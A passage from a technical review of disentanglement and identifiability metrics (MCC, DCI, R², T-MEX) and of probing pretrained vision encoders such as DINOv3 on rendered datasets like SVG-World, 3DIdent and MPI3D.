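- It should not change when the factors become correlated, if the code is built in the same way.
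- It should be 1 when the code recovers every freely varying factor, and lower when the code misses one.
- It should not change when the code gains dimensions but recovers the factors just as well as before.
- It should be about 0 for noise, whatever the number of dimensions and samples.

A high score is a false positive if the code has not recovered the factors, and a low score is a false negative if the code has recovered them. None of the tested scores has all four properties, and the table lists the main failures.

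| Code | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| linear mixture of strongly correlated factors | MCC | up to 0.97 |
| one factor kept, nine independent factors dropped | MCC | 1.0 |
| linear mixtures, going from 1.5 to 10 dimensions per factor | DCI disentanglement | rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 |
| each factor spread over 2 dimensions, then over 10 | MCC | falls from about 0.85 to 0.65 |
| noise, with half as many dimensions as samples | MCC | 0.83 |

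### Mixed codes and correlated factors

A small example shows how correlation raises MCC. Let z₁ and z₂ have unit variance and correlation ρ, and let the code be c₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ + 2z₂. The covariance of z₁ with c₁ is 2 + ρ, and the variance of c₁ is 5 + 4ρ, so

corr(z₁, c₁) = (2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ)

The correlation of z₂ with c₂ is the same, so this value is also the MCC. It is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.98 when ρ = 0.8, even though the formula for the code has not changed and both dimensions still mix both factors. Someone comparing encoders trained on two datasets could mistake the higher score for better separation.

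Joshi and colleagues state the result more generally. They write that for a linearly mixed code, MCC approaches 1 as the correlation approaches either 1 or −1. The code c₁ = z₁ + z₂, c₂ = z₁ − z₂ is a counterexample. Its MCC is

½ [√((1 + ρ)/2) + √((1 − ρ)/2)]

which is 0.71 for independent factors, 0.63 at ρ = 0.8, and approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. Correlation lowers the score of this code.

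The derivation in their appendix covers a narrower case than the general statement. It assumes the mixed dimensions are z₂ + εz₃ and εz₂ + z₃ with ε between 0 and 1, so both weights are positive and each dimension weights its own factor more heavily. The code 2z₁ + z₂, z₁ + 2z₂ fits this pattern with ε = ½, but the sum and difference do not.

The statement holds in the limit of perfect correlation. As ρ approaches 1, z₂ becomes a copy of z₁, so a code dimension az₁ + bz₂ becomes (a + b)z₁, which correlates perfectly with both factors unless a + b = 0. MCC therefore approaches 1 for almost any mixture, but it may get close only at extreme correlations. The dimension z₁ − 0.9z₂ has a correlation of 0.46 with z₁ at ρ = 0.8 and only 0.65 at ρ = 0.99. At moderate correlations, MCC can rise or fall as ρ increases, depending on the signs of the weights. Yao and colleagues, who raised the same objection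 to MCC a year earlier, similarly overstate it when they say that such a mixture gets the highest score of 1, which it reaches only in the limit.

Joshi and colleagues measure mixing by the condition number of the mixing matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch, and say that a condition number of 1 means no mixing. But a 45-degree rotation also has a condition number of 1, and it blends two factors evenly. The matrix for 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ has a condition number of 3, although it blends the factors less evenly than the rotation does. Their charts of scores against the condition number therefore show how the scores respond to uneven stretching, which is not the same as mixing.

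According to the paper, DCI disentanglement has the opposite problem, because it falls almost to zero with even moderate mixing. A near-zero score is correct for a mixed code if the theorem under test guarantees one factor per dimension, and is a false negative only if the theorem guarantees recovery up to a linear map.

### Missing factors

The test of missing factors uses a code that keeps some of ten factors, each rescaled, and drops the rest. MCC stays at 1.0 even when only one factor is left, because this version of the score averages over matched pairs only. The formula given earlier avoids this failure by dividing by the number of factors, which would give 0.1 here. Anyone reporting MCC for a code with fewer dimensions than factors should therefore say which version they used.

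According to the paper's overview, DCI disentanglement stays perfect after nine of the ten factors are lost, but the detailed results show a steady decline. The choice of probe may explain the difference. With a lasso, a factor that no code dimension predicts gets weights of zero and drops out of the score, so the score stays at 1. Tree-based importances are usually shares that add up to 1 for every factor, even one that the trees cannot predict. If a single code dimension remains, it then gets full importance for all ten factors and looks completely entangled.

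R² behaves sensibly when the factors are independent, since a code that keeps m of d factors scores about m/d. It also stays near 1 when the dropped factor is the cube of one the code keeps. But when the dropped factor depends on two others, as voltage does on current and resistance, the score falls as if the code had lost independent information. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current score detects this kind of redundancy.

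That conclusion depends on the probe. For normally distributed factors, a linear probe predicts 60% of the variance of z₁³ from z₁, and none of the variance of a product of two independent factors with mean zero. With nine of ten factors kept, the average R² would be 0.96 for the cube and 0.90 for the product, which is close to the pattern they report. They describe the probe as nonlinear here and as linear elsewhere. A polynomial of degree 2 would recover the product exactly, and the kernel probe used on Causal3DIdent would too, with enough data.

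They also rate R² as unaffected by correlation between the factors and recommend it for correlated data. This holds for a code that keeps every factor but not for one that drops some. Suppose ten factors all have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and the code keeps one of them. A linear probe then explains all of the variance in that factor and 64% of the variance in each of the others, so the average R² is 0.68, compared with 0.10 if the factors were independent. Their own results show the same effect, since R² is above m/d when the factors are correlated. For the same reason, a probe given only the object's class predicted part of its rotation in Causal3DIdent.

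### Extra dimensions

DCI disentanglement rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 as linear mixtures are added, although every dimension still blends all five factors. This is probably because a few of the many random mixtures happen to lie close to a single factor. If each dimension is a random direction in the space of five factors, the best of seven or eight typically has a correlation of about 0.69 with a given factor, and the best of 50 about 0.88. A probe predicting that factor will put most of its weight on the best dimension, so the importance matrix looks more disentangled as dimensions are added. But even the best of 50 takes nearly a quarter of its variance from the other four factors.

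MCC falls when a code spreads each factor over several dimensions. With two dimensions per factor, the code is the sine and cosine of the factor. With more, it divides the factor's range into intervals and assigns each one a dimension that is active only when the factor lies inside it. No single dimension follows the factor over its whole range, so MCC drops from about 0.85 with two dimensions to 0.65 with ten. DCI disentanglement stays near 1 because each dimension still responds to only one factor.

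A low MCC is correct here if the theorem guarantees one dimension per factor, but it is misleading for a method such as CITRIS, whose guarantee covers only whole blocks of dimensions.

All the scores stayed stable only when the larger code consisted of rescaled copies. R² collapsed when the extra dimensions were nonlinear functions of several factors. The paper is again inconsistent, since its overview lists R² as robust to extra dimensions but its summary of the four properties marks it as failing that test.

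### What noise scores

Chance correlations explain why MCC is above zero for noise. With n samples, the correlation between a noise dimension and a factor has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC then picks out large correlations by matching, and the largest of m such draws is about √(2 log m) standard deviations from zero, using the natural logarithm. Joshi and colleagues therefore estimate the MCC of noise as

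√(2 log m / n)

They conclude that the ratio of dimensions to samples, m/n, governs the error, and that MCC is unreliable when m/n exceeds about 0.1. But the formula contains the logarithm of m, so doubling both m and n nearly halves the quantity under the square root, even though m/n stays the same. The table applies the formula to several sizes.

| Dimensions m | Samples n | m/n | MCC of noise, by the formula |
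|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

The noise score falls by a factor of ten across the top three rows, though their ratio is the same. The next two rows are close to the paper's examples of evaluations past its threshold, which are a language model with 4,096 dimensions tested on a few hundred samples and a 64-dimensional code tested on 500. Nobody would mistake a score of 0.13 or 0.20 for successful recovery, but either could make weak encoders harder to compare. The bottom row uses a ten-dimensional code and all of 3DIdent's test images.

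The theorem the paper cites for its formula also contains the logarithm. In *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, Cai and Jiang (2011) prove that the largest chance correlation between any two of p independent variables, each measured n times, approaches 2√(log p / n). This holds even when p is far larger than n, as long as log p is small compared with n. For 4,096 variables and 8,192 samples, the largest of more than eight million correlations would be about 0.06.

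The alarming score of 0.83 appears to come from only 20 samples. Joshi and colleagues print the formula's value beside the observed score for four ratios. The formula's values (0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68) fit ten dimensions with 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples, and 0.83 is the observed score for the third.

Even with only 20 samples, ten dimensions of noise should not reach an MCC of 0.83. MCC cannot exceed the average of each factor's best correlation with any code dimension, which is about 0.42 in this case. The paper attributes the gap between 0.83 and the formula's 0.48 to the roughness of the formula, a large-sample approximation, but the formula's value is already slightly too high. The code may have computed MCC on a held-out fifth of the data, as the paper does for scores that need a trained probe. That would leave four samples, and matching ten noise dimensions to ten factors would then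 give between 0.8 and 0.9.

Reporting the score of a random code of the same size is still good advice, because it takes almost no compute and replaces any rule of thumb. On rendered datasets with thousands of test images, though, the score of the raw input is usually a harder baseline to beat. Noise does not inflate R² on held-out data in this way, since a probe that has fitted chance patterns predicts new samples no better than the mean does. DCI disentanglement is moderately inflated when samples are few.

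### T-MEX: testing each link separately

Yao and colleagues designed T-MEX for factors that depend on one another, and it was the score that separated a good encoder from a corrupted one in their simulation. The theory's predictions form a table with a row for each part of the code and a column for each factor. A cell contains 1 if the part should respond to the factor and 0 if it should not. T-MEX counts the cells where the test results differ from the predictions, so 0 is the best score.

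Holding the other factors fixed removes the effect of correlation. In the example with 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, each dimension depends on both factors at any correlation below 1, so T-MEX is 2 whether ρ is 0 or 0.8. In Yao and colleagues' simulation, an encoder trained for only 51 steps had R² scores of 0.83 and 0.87 on two factors it should have ignored, and 0.67 on the one it should have recovered. Its T-MEX averaged 1.18 out of a possible 3. They also applied T-MEX to 2,400 models that classify grooming in videos of ants. Among the models with more than 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates of how a chemical exposure affected grooming than those with a T-MEX of 1.

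A perfect code can score above 0 because each test has some chance of a false alarm. If the tests use a 5% significance level and detect every real dependence, the expected score of a perfect code is at most 0.05 times the number of zeros in the table. In the simulation, that is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, close to the good encoder's 0.12. For 3DIdent, with ten factors and ten code dimensions, the table has 90 zeros, so a perfect code could have an expected T-MEX of up to 4.5. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests when they all use the same samples.

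The tests detect whether a link exists but do not measure its strength, which is a drawback on large rendered datasets. With 25,000 images, a simple linear test at the 5% level would detect a partial correlation of 0.02 almost nine times in ten. Such a leak accounts for only 0.04% of the variance, and any trained encoder is likely to have leaks at least that large. The total also does not show the type of error. With two factors and two code dimensions, a fully mixed code and pure noise both score 2, although the first has two links too many and the second has two too few. The table of test results shows the difference, so it is worth printing alongside the total.

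Joshi and colleagues found that, for a perfect code, T-MEX stayed constant as the correlation between factors rose, while MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. They rate T-MEX as failing on redundant factors and on extra dimensions, and as only partly satisfying the other two properties. The failure on redundant factors follows from the definition of T-MEX. If z₂ is the cube of z₁, fixing z₂ also fixes z₁, which leaves no variation for the test to use. T-MEX also returned no value when there were very few samples.

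### Choosing a score for a rendered dataset

The paper's checklist lists MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement as reliable when the factors are independent and the code has as many dimensions as there are factors. 3DIdent with a ten-dimensional code meets both conditions, so none of the failures above applies, and the large gap in MCC between the unbounded code and the box-shaped one is a real difference between the encoders.

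Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out discrete factors, so its results do not directly apply to the shapes in dSprites and 3D Shapes or the object classes in Causal3DIdent. The study also leaves out encoders with random outputs, such as those of VAEs, and its correlated factors depend on one another only linearly. Joshi and colleagues deliberately used artificial codes and left a systematic study of trained encoders to future work, so it is unknown how often trained encoders produce codes that make these scores misleading. They published the work at a conference in August 2026, with a suite of tests that others can run on new scores.

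When factors are correlated in the training images, researchers can use a renderer, unlike a set of photographs, to make test images with independent factors, as Lippe and colleagues did for CITRIS. But some images in such a test set combine factor values that were rare or absent in training, and encoders can fail on new combinations, as they did on dSprites. A low score may then reflect poor generalisation, so it helps to report the score on the training distribution too.

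With these points in mind, the datasets call for different scores:

| Dataset | What matters for scoring | Suitable scores | Control to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, 3D Shapes | independent factors, discrete shape | MCC for the ordered factors; DCI disentanglement or MIG if shape is included | several random seeds |
| 3DIdent | ten independent, continuous factors | linear R² for a linear guarantee; MCC for one factor per dimension | scores of the raw images and of a supervised encoder |
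| Causal3DIdent | dependent factors, discrete class | kernel R² for content, accuracy for class | the score from class alone |
| Temporal Causal3DIdent | dependent factors, a block of code for each | R² of every block on every factor | test images with independent factors |
| Multimodal3DIdent | colour depends on position | accuracy for shape and position, kernel R² for colour | the version with independent factors |
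| 3DIdentBox | content and style known in each dataset | kernel R² for each group | the half without causal dependence |

The choice between the scores in each row should depend on the guarantee being tested. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) does this on synthetic data, reporting MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of single factors and R² where it guarantees only approximate recovery of a group. When a dataset has dependent factors and a theorem guarantees one factor per dimension, no single score in the table is enough, because linear R² cannot detect mixing and MCC changes with the correlation between factors. T-MEX can then show which links exist between dimensions and factors, and a test set with independent factors can show how strong those links are.

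## SVG-World: probing pretrained vision models

Nearly all the encoders discussed so far were trained on the same kind of rendered images later used to test them. Most people who use an image encoder choose one pretrained on photographs, and rendered images can test those encoders too. Kutluozen and colleagues did this with cartoon scenes they call SVG-World. They mainly tested DINOv3, a Meta encoder trained without labels on about 1.7 billion images. They kept it frozen and trained only the probes.

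### One layout in two styles

Thirty-two numbers describe each scene, and 20 of them change the picture. Those 20 give the horizontal position, depth, facing direction and skin hue of each of four people, and the horizontal position and depth of each of two animals. The remaining 12 stand for shirt colours, which the renderer keeps fixed.

The renderer can draw the same list in two styles. In AquaWorld the animals are a dolphin and a turtle, and in WestWorld they are a brown horse and a white horse. Each style has 10,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, and DINOv3 divides each image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches.

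Kutluozen and colleagues wanted a benchmark with five properties:

- (a) a short, complete list of continuous factors
- (b) a renderer that always draws the same picture from the same list
- (c) enough visual detail for a frozen encoder to produce a varied code
- (d) several objects in one scene, to test whether the code keeps each object's properties together
- (e) a second visual style with the same layout

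They credit dSprites and 3D Shapes with (a) to (c) but not (d) or (e). Crediting them with (a) is a little generous, since both datasets store their factors on a grid. SVG-World itself makes limited use of (d). Each person and animal moves only within its own lane, so a probe can tell the figures apart by position.

### Decodable without being linearly represented

Even a perfect probe score leaves open how much of the code the factors account for, so Kutluozen and colleagues define a stricter property. A code is a "linear world model" of the factors if

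f(x) = W z̃ + μ + ε

Here z̃ is the list of factors, decorrelated and rescaled to unit variance; W is a matrix; and μ is a constant. The remainder ε must be uncorrelated with the factors, and its variance must be small compared with that of W z̃.

Suppose a code has 768 dimensions, the standard size for DINOv3, all with unit variance. Twelve of them equal the twelve positions in SVG-World, and the other 756 follow something unrelated. A linear probe recovers the positions exactly, with an R² of 1. But a linear regression in the opposite direction, from the positions to the whole code, explains only 12/768, or 1.6%, of the code's variance. The positions are linearly decodable, but the code is far from a linear world model of them.

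This reverse R² has a ceiling below 1 for most codes. Twelve factors can account for at most twelve directions in the code, so they cannot explain more variance than its twelve strongest directions contain. If a code gave all 20 active factors of SVG-World equal variance and contained nothing else, the twelve positions would explain 60% of the variance, which is also the ceiling. It therefore makes sense to divide the reverse R² by the ceiling, which would give this code a score of 1.

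A network's reverse R² can depend on how it is trained. In the simulation with two factors, the untrained network had a reverse R² of about 0.2. Kutluozen and colleagues also trained networks of the same size to report the factors, which gave a reverse R² of 0.78 after ordinary training and 0.99 when training also penalized large weights. A linear probe on any of these codes scored 1.000. The penalty discourages storing a factor in a faint direction, because the readout would need large weights to amplify it.

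Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, use a more lenient test. They discard the part of the code that linear probes ignore, then check whether the rest is a sum of separate vectors, such as one for "heart" plus one for "large". Across several families of pretrained encoders, on dSprites, MPI3D and rendered animals, such sums explained 40–60% of the variance, against 12–42% for a random baseline. Even the part of the code that probes use is therefore only partly additive. Probes also generalized better to unseen combinations of factors on encoders with more additive codes, but this correlation between models does not show that additivity causes the better generalization.

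### Position, and the raw pixels

Kutluozen and colleagues report SVG-World scores only for the twelve positions. They tested six vision transformers and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and took one summary vector from the end of each network. Among the transformers, the DINO models were trained without labels, DeiT on labelled photographs, and CLIP on images with captions. As a control, the researchers probed an untrained, randomly initialized copy of each network. The table gives trained and untrained scores, averaged over the two styles.

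| Encoder | Linear R² | Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | Correlation when the style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
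| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| raw pixels (32 × 32) | 0.995 | 0.42 | – |

The probe decodes position well from every trained transformer, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.91. It reaches 0.45 to 0.74 on their untrained copies, so a fair part of the score does not depend on training the transformer. The size of that part depends on the probe's ridge penalty. The untrained DINOv3 base model scored 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with one chosen by cross-validation. The untrained features have 14 to 29 times less variance, so the same penalty restricts their probe much more.

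Pretraining matters most for the animals, which are smaller than the people. With the fixed penalty, DINOv3 scored 0.87 on the animals' positions and its untrained copy scored 0.17. On the people's positions, they scored 0.89 and 0.41.

A linear probe on shrunken raw images (bottom row) recovers the positions almost perfectly, better than any encoder. This is likely because, when a figure slides across a plain background, the sum of its pixel values, each multiplied by its column number, rises linearly with its position. Position in SVG-World is therefore already linear in the pixels, and the trained transformers make it slightly harder to read. On 3DIdent, the raw images scored only 5.25%, because the teapot also turns and changes colour under a moving light.

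Raw pixels also reach a larger share of their ceiling (0.42) than any of the transformers in the table, the closest being the small DINOv3 at 0.38. DINOv3 base overtakes the pixels, with 0.47, when the average of its patch vectors replaces the summary vector. Kutluozen and colleagues compare encoders mainly with untrained copies, and by that measure pretraining adds a great deal. The pixel result suggests that some of the information credited to pretraining was already in the image and that random networks scramble it.

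Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, built a control for this problem into the renders. Each scene shows a red and a blue sphere, and as the camera moves around them, the renderer adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep the centres of both spheres on the same two pixels. A probe then has to find the viewing direction from size, shading, shadows and the floor. Ding also trained a small network only on measurements of the spheres and their shadows. On new camera positions close to the training ones, this network had an average error of 2.4°, as good as most of the eight pretrained models, so a good score in that range could have come from a few simple measurements. On positions further away, the network's error rose to 63°, where guessing gives 90°. Seven of the eight pretrained models stayed between 6° and 8°, while the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 had an error of 22°.

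### Moving the probe to the other style

SVG-World has two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, which let Kutluozen and colleagues test whether probes transfer between them. They fitted a probe for each position on one style and applied it unchanged to the other, in both directions. They subtracted each style's average code first, so a constant shift between the styles does not affect the result. The probes transfer only if position changes the code in similar directions in both styles.

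They scored the result by the correlation between predicted and true positions because the two styles also stretch the code differently. Without a correction for this stretching, the transferred R² fell to −58.8.

With DINOv3's patch vectors, the average correlation was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.51 and 0.23 for the untrained copy. Squaring the DINOv3 correlations shows that a rescaled probe would explain roughly 83% of the variance within a style and 42% across styles. The summary vector did worse across styles, with an R² of 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, even after the researchers rescaled its predictions using half of the target images.

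Kutluozen and colleagues emphasize that the advantage over the untrained network hardly changes (0.41 within a style, 0.42 across styles), and they conclude that pretraining contributes independently of style. The two figures are close partly because the penalty is fixed. With a tuned penalty, the untrained copy does much better within one style, and the advantage there is only 0.22. They also write that the directions transfer "as cleanly as they exist within a single world", but the fall from 0.91 to 0.65 contradicts this. In their closing discussion, they call the directions partially stable, which fits the results.

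The results for the other encoders are less reassuring. An untrained copy of CLIP transfers almost as well as trained CLIP (0.31 against 0.34), and the untrained ResNet-50 transfers better than the trained one. A probe can evidently transfer across this change of style even if the encoder has learned nothing about position, perhaps because figures occupy similar parts of the picture in both worlds. A raw-pixel score would show how much of the transfer comes from this, but the paper does not report one.

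Stability also depends on what changes in the scene. In the image generator PixArt-α, Ding found that as the viewing direction changes, the difference between the two spheres' codes moves within a single plane shared by all scenes. New floors and new lighting barely moved the plane, with overlaps of 0.98 and 0.90, where 1 means identical. Recolouring the spheres tilted it more (0.48), although the original plane still explained nearly as much variance as one fitted to the recoloured scenes. When scanned household objects replaced the spheres, none of the eight models still had a shared plane, and each pair of objects had its own.

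Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested a much larger change of appearance. They measured how a code moves when "two" becomes "three" in pictures of dots, spheres, raised fingers and handwritten digits. Within each kind of picture, all 46 encoders had a consistent direction for this step. Between kinds of picture, the directions agreed detectably in only 47% of cases. The share was 82% for the change from ancient to modern objects and 18% for dry to wet. They use the term "fragmented linearity" for this pattern, in which a model can have a clean direction in each kind of picture but no common one. It was least common in encoders with the strongest directions to start with, such as CLIP and its relatives.

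Detecting agreement is an easier standard than transferring a probe, so the 47% is not directly comparable with the correlations from SVG-World. But both results are reasons not to conclude from a probe fitted in one setting that the encoder has "a direction for position" or "a direction for three" in other settings.

### Facing direction, rotation and colour

Facing direction and skin hue vary in every SVG-World scene, but there are no published scores for either. Facing would be awkward to score because the renderer turns a number between 0 and 1 into one of four directions. An image therefore shows only which quarter of the range the number came from, so even a perfect probe could not exceed an R² of 15/16, or about 0.94.

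Other rendered tests suggest that rotation is harder to recover than position, at least in some images. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) generated pairs of overlaid point clouds that differ by one shift, change of scale or rotation. Linear probes on five frozen encoders identified the direction of shifts and scalings with 97–100% accuracy, but the direction of rotations with only 57–78%. Most of the models in Ding's tests gave the viewing direction to within 5°, however, so pretrained encoders do not generally lose information about angles. A shaded object on a tiled floor contains many more clues to an angle than two sets of dots do.

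Kutluozen and colleagues also tested colour recovery on SVG-Faces, the testbed they built before SVG-World. Each image shows one smiley face with 15 continuous factors. Nine describe its geometry, such as the size of the face and the curve of the mouth, and six give the hue, saturation and brightness of the skin and the eyes. Linear probes on DINOv3 recovered all nine geometric factors with a correlation of at least 0.98. The correlation was 0.93 for skin hue and between 0.82 and 0.91 for the eye colour factors, with eye hue lowest.

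Part of the shortfall for hue comes from the probe. Hue covers the whole colour circle in SVG-Faces, as it does in 3DIdentBox, so its numerical value jumps where the circle closes, and a linear probe cannot follow that jump. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) finds that models combining an image encoder with a language model arrange hues in a closed loop, with the greens bunched together. A probe that predicts a point on a circle would be a fairer test, as it was for the angles in Temporal Causal3DIdent.

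SVG-Faces was meant as a consistency check, and its results agree with those from SVG-World. In both datasets, an untrained network's features were enough for anything that fills many pixels, and pretraining helped on small parts. On SVG-Faces, the untrained network matched DINOv3 on the position and size of the face and on skin colour, with an R² above 0.85. On the eyes, the mouth and eye colour, it scored at most 0.23, while DINOv3 scored 0.67 to 0.99.

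The reverse regression gave different results on the two datasets. On SVG-World, the factors explained about ten times as much of DINOv3's code as of the untrained network's. On SVG-Faces, the figures were 0.47 for DINOv3 and 0.34 for the untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that one large face accounts for most of the variation in the pixels, so even a random network's code mostly follows the factors, but they have not tested this.

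They also fitted probes on part of a factor's range and tested them outside it. For face size, DINOv3 kept an R² of 0.96, while the untrained network fell to 0.20. For skin hue both scores were negative, and for saturation the untrained network scored higher. Schott and colleagues had found that encoders extrapolate badly when their own training leaves out part of a range. Here only the probe's training had such a gap, so good extrapolation in size shows that the encoder's representation changes steadily as the face grows.

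The probes did much worse on pictures with two faces, with R² below about 0.45 for every factor. The faces can appear anywhere, and the factors of the left-hand face come first in the list. Predicting that face's eye colour requires finding which face is further left, and a weighted sum cannot make that comparison. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence about the encoder than they seem, and the fixed lanes in SVG-World avoid this problem.

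### When the encoder never saw the renderer

No identifiability theorem covers a probe of DINOv3 on cartoon scenes. The model was not trained on pairs of these scenes, and nothing in its objective favours the twelve positions over the thousands of other things that vary in photographs. A score such as MCC, which requires one code dimension per factor, would be unsuitable. With 768 dimensions for 12 factors, high scores are also more likely by chance, as the tests with noise showed, so the results need to be compared with those of an untrained network of the same size. Extra dimensions do not inflate reverse R², because every dimension that follows something other than the factors lowers it.

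Reverse R² is a poor measure of quality. From the small to the large DINOv3, linear R² rises from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse R² falls from 0.26 to 0.17. The larger model probably encodes more besides these positions. Kutluozen and colleagues say one should not expect a general-purpose encoder to be a linear world model of any short list of factors.

The choice of layer matters too. They probed the end of each network on SVG-World, but Gazak and colleagues got their best scores in the middle and later layers, and the best layer in Ding's tests varied widely between models. In an extreme case from *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026), linear probes at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, identified the shape of rendered objects almost perfectly but had a negative R² for horizontal position. The results might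 have been different at another layer.

A low score is also hard to interpret because the images may be unlike anything in the encoder's training data. On dSprites, DINOv3's linear R² was only 0.42, but raw pixels scored only 0.50, so much of the difficulty lies in the task rather than in the unfamiliar flat white shapes. For example, the orientation of the squares can't be determined from the image. DINOv3 scored 0.96 on 3D Shapes, whose rooms are no more like photographs than the dSprites images are.

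Researchers have several ways to check for this. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) shows each colour both as a flat patch and on a shaded sphere, because photographs seldom contain uniform fields of colour. For *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,618 3D models of everyday objects and first made sure that standard classifiers could recognize them. For each object, a search program varied the camera, light and background until a classifier named it correctly. All three classifiers failed on only five objects, which were recognized once the camera moved closer. After this check, failures under other settings can be attributed to those settings. In tests of 20 classifiers, the camera's distance and height caused the most failures.

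Unfamiliar pictures do not always lower a score, however. Sophon's dot pictures contain no objects, yet probes recover the shifts between them almost perfectly. When Ding replaced the plain spheres with scanned objects under realistic light, the pictures looked more like photographs, but the plane that all the scenes had shared disappeared. The variety of the objects explains this better than unfamiliarity does, and the probes had only 33 training scenes from which to learn that variety.

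## From renders to photographs and a physical optical bench

Nearly all the scores so far come from rendered images, but people mostly want encoders for photographs. A photograph can differ from a render in three ways. Its pixels may differ even when the scene is the same, because real cameras and surfaces are more complicated than simulated ones. Image formation may not be invertible, either because different scenes give the same picture or because noise gives a different picture of the same scene each time. And for most photographs, nobody can list the factors. Between 2019 and 2025, four research groups moved the tests closer to real images while keeping a list of known factors, which helps to separate the three problems.

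### One robot arm, photographed and rendered

In 2019, Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, introduced MPI3D, which shows the same scene in photographs, realistic renders and simple renders. A robot arm holds a 3D-printed object inside a closed rig with its own lamps, and black sheets keep out all other light. Seven factors describe each image:

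| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| object colour | 6 |
| object shape | 6 |
| object size | 2 (about 45 or 65 mm across) |
| camera height | 3 |
| background colour | 3 |
| arm's rotation about a vertical axis | 40, over 180° |
| arm's rotation about a horizontal axis | 40, over 180° |

Each version contains all 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 combinations. The team set every factor, so it knows the values for the photographs as well as the renders. The objects look the same after certain rotations, so the team made sure the arm never turns them about those axes. The arm's position can therefore be determined from the photographs.

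For the realistic renders, the team imported the design files it had used to build the rig, adjusted surfaces and camera positions by hand to match photographs, and simulated the paths of light rays. By eye, the results are practically indistinguishable from the photographs. The simple renders use a faster renderer and a simplified model of the scene.

Gondal and colleagues trained 270 models, using the six VAE methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared, each with five settings, three random seeds and three versions of the data. The models reconstructed the photographs least accurately and the simple renders most accurately. Models trained on either kind of render scored poorly on MIG when tested on photographs, and much better when the training and test images came from the same version. Scores varied a lot between runs, but every method showed this drop.

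A render that looks real to people is therefore not close enough to a photograph for an encoder, which may depend on small, systematic differences in colour or texture that people overlook. The test was also mild, because the photographs were shrunk from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before they were given to the models. If shrinking averages each block of 8 by 8 pixels, it reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to an eighth.

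Settings transferred better than trained models did. Gondal and colleagues picked the method and setting that scored best on renders and compared it on photographs with a randomly chosen model. Their pick did better 72% of the time when they used realistic renders and 78% when they used simple ones, compared with 50% by chance. Locatello and colleagues had found that settings transferred poorly between datasets, but those datasets showed different scenes, whereas the versions of MPI3D share their factors and layout. Someone who wants to separate the factors of a real scene could therefore render it, tune a method on the renders, where the factors are known, and then train it on unlabelled photographs.

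Gondal and colleagues were surprised that the simple renders did better than the realistic ones. However, the procedure picks only one winner for each disentanglement score, so each percentage depends on a few settings, and a difference of six points is weak evidence that either kind of render is better. Researchers have also used the photographs to check results from other renders. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, for example, repeated their augmentation study on them.

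### Renders redrawn by a diffusion model

Building a robot rig is expensive, so in *BLURD* (2024), Repasky, Dick and Abbasnejad tried to add photographic detail with software instead. Blender first renders a person from nine factors, including age, hair colour, shirt colour and camera angle. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then redraws the render as a photograph. To keep the redrawn picture faithful to the factors, they give the generator a text description, a depth map, a map of surface directions, a coarse colour palette and the render itself with a little noise added. For comparison, they also made one version from the text alone and another from the text and the two maps.

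People rated the realism of the renders at 2.42 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the fully controlled images at 3.98. Images made from text alone scored 4.19 and real celebrity photographs 4.70. The additional control therefore lowered the realism rating by about 0.2 points.

Repasky and colleagues used the images to test CLIP, which can classify an image by choosing the caption that best matches it. CLIP was more accurate on the fully controlled images than on the renders for almost every factor, although both sets had the same factor values. On the renders, it often labelled people as Caucasian whatever race the software had been given. A low score on renders may therefore be partly due to the images themselves.

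This comparison is somewhat circular, however. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its text prompt with a CLIP text encoder, so the images partly reflect how CLIP represents the caption. When the captions listed all the factors, CLIP did better on the loosely controlled images than on the fully controlled ones, even though colours in the loosely controlled images often bleed between the hair, shirt and background. A test of whether an image shows the right factors should score the fully controlled images higher. Repasky and colleagues suggest that the bleeding comes from CLIP's representation.

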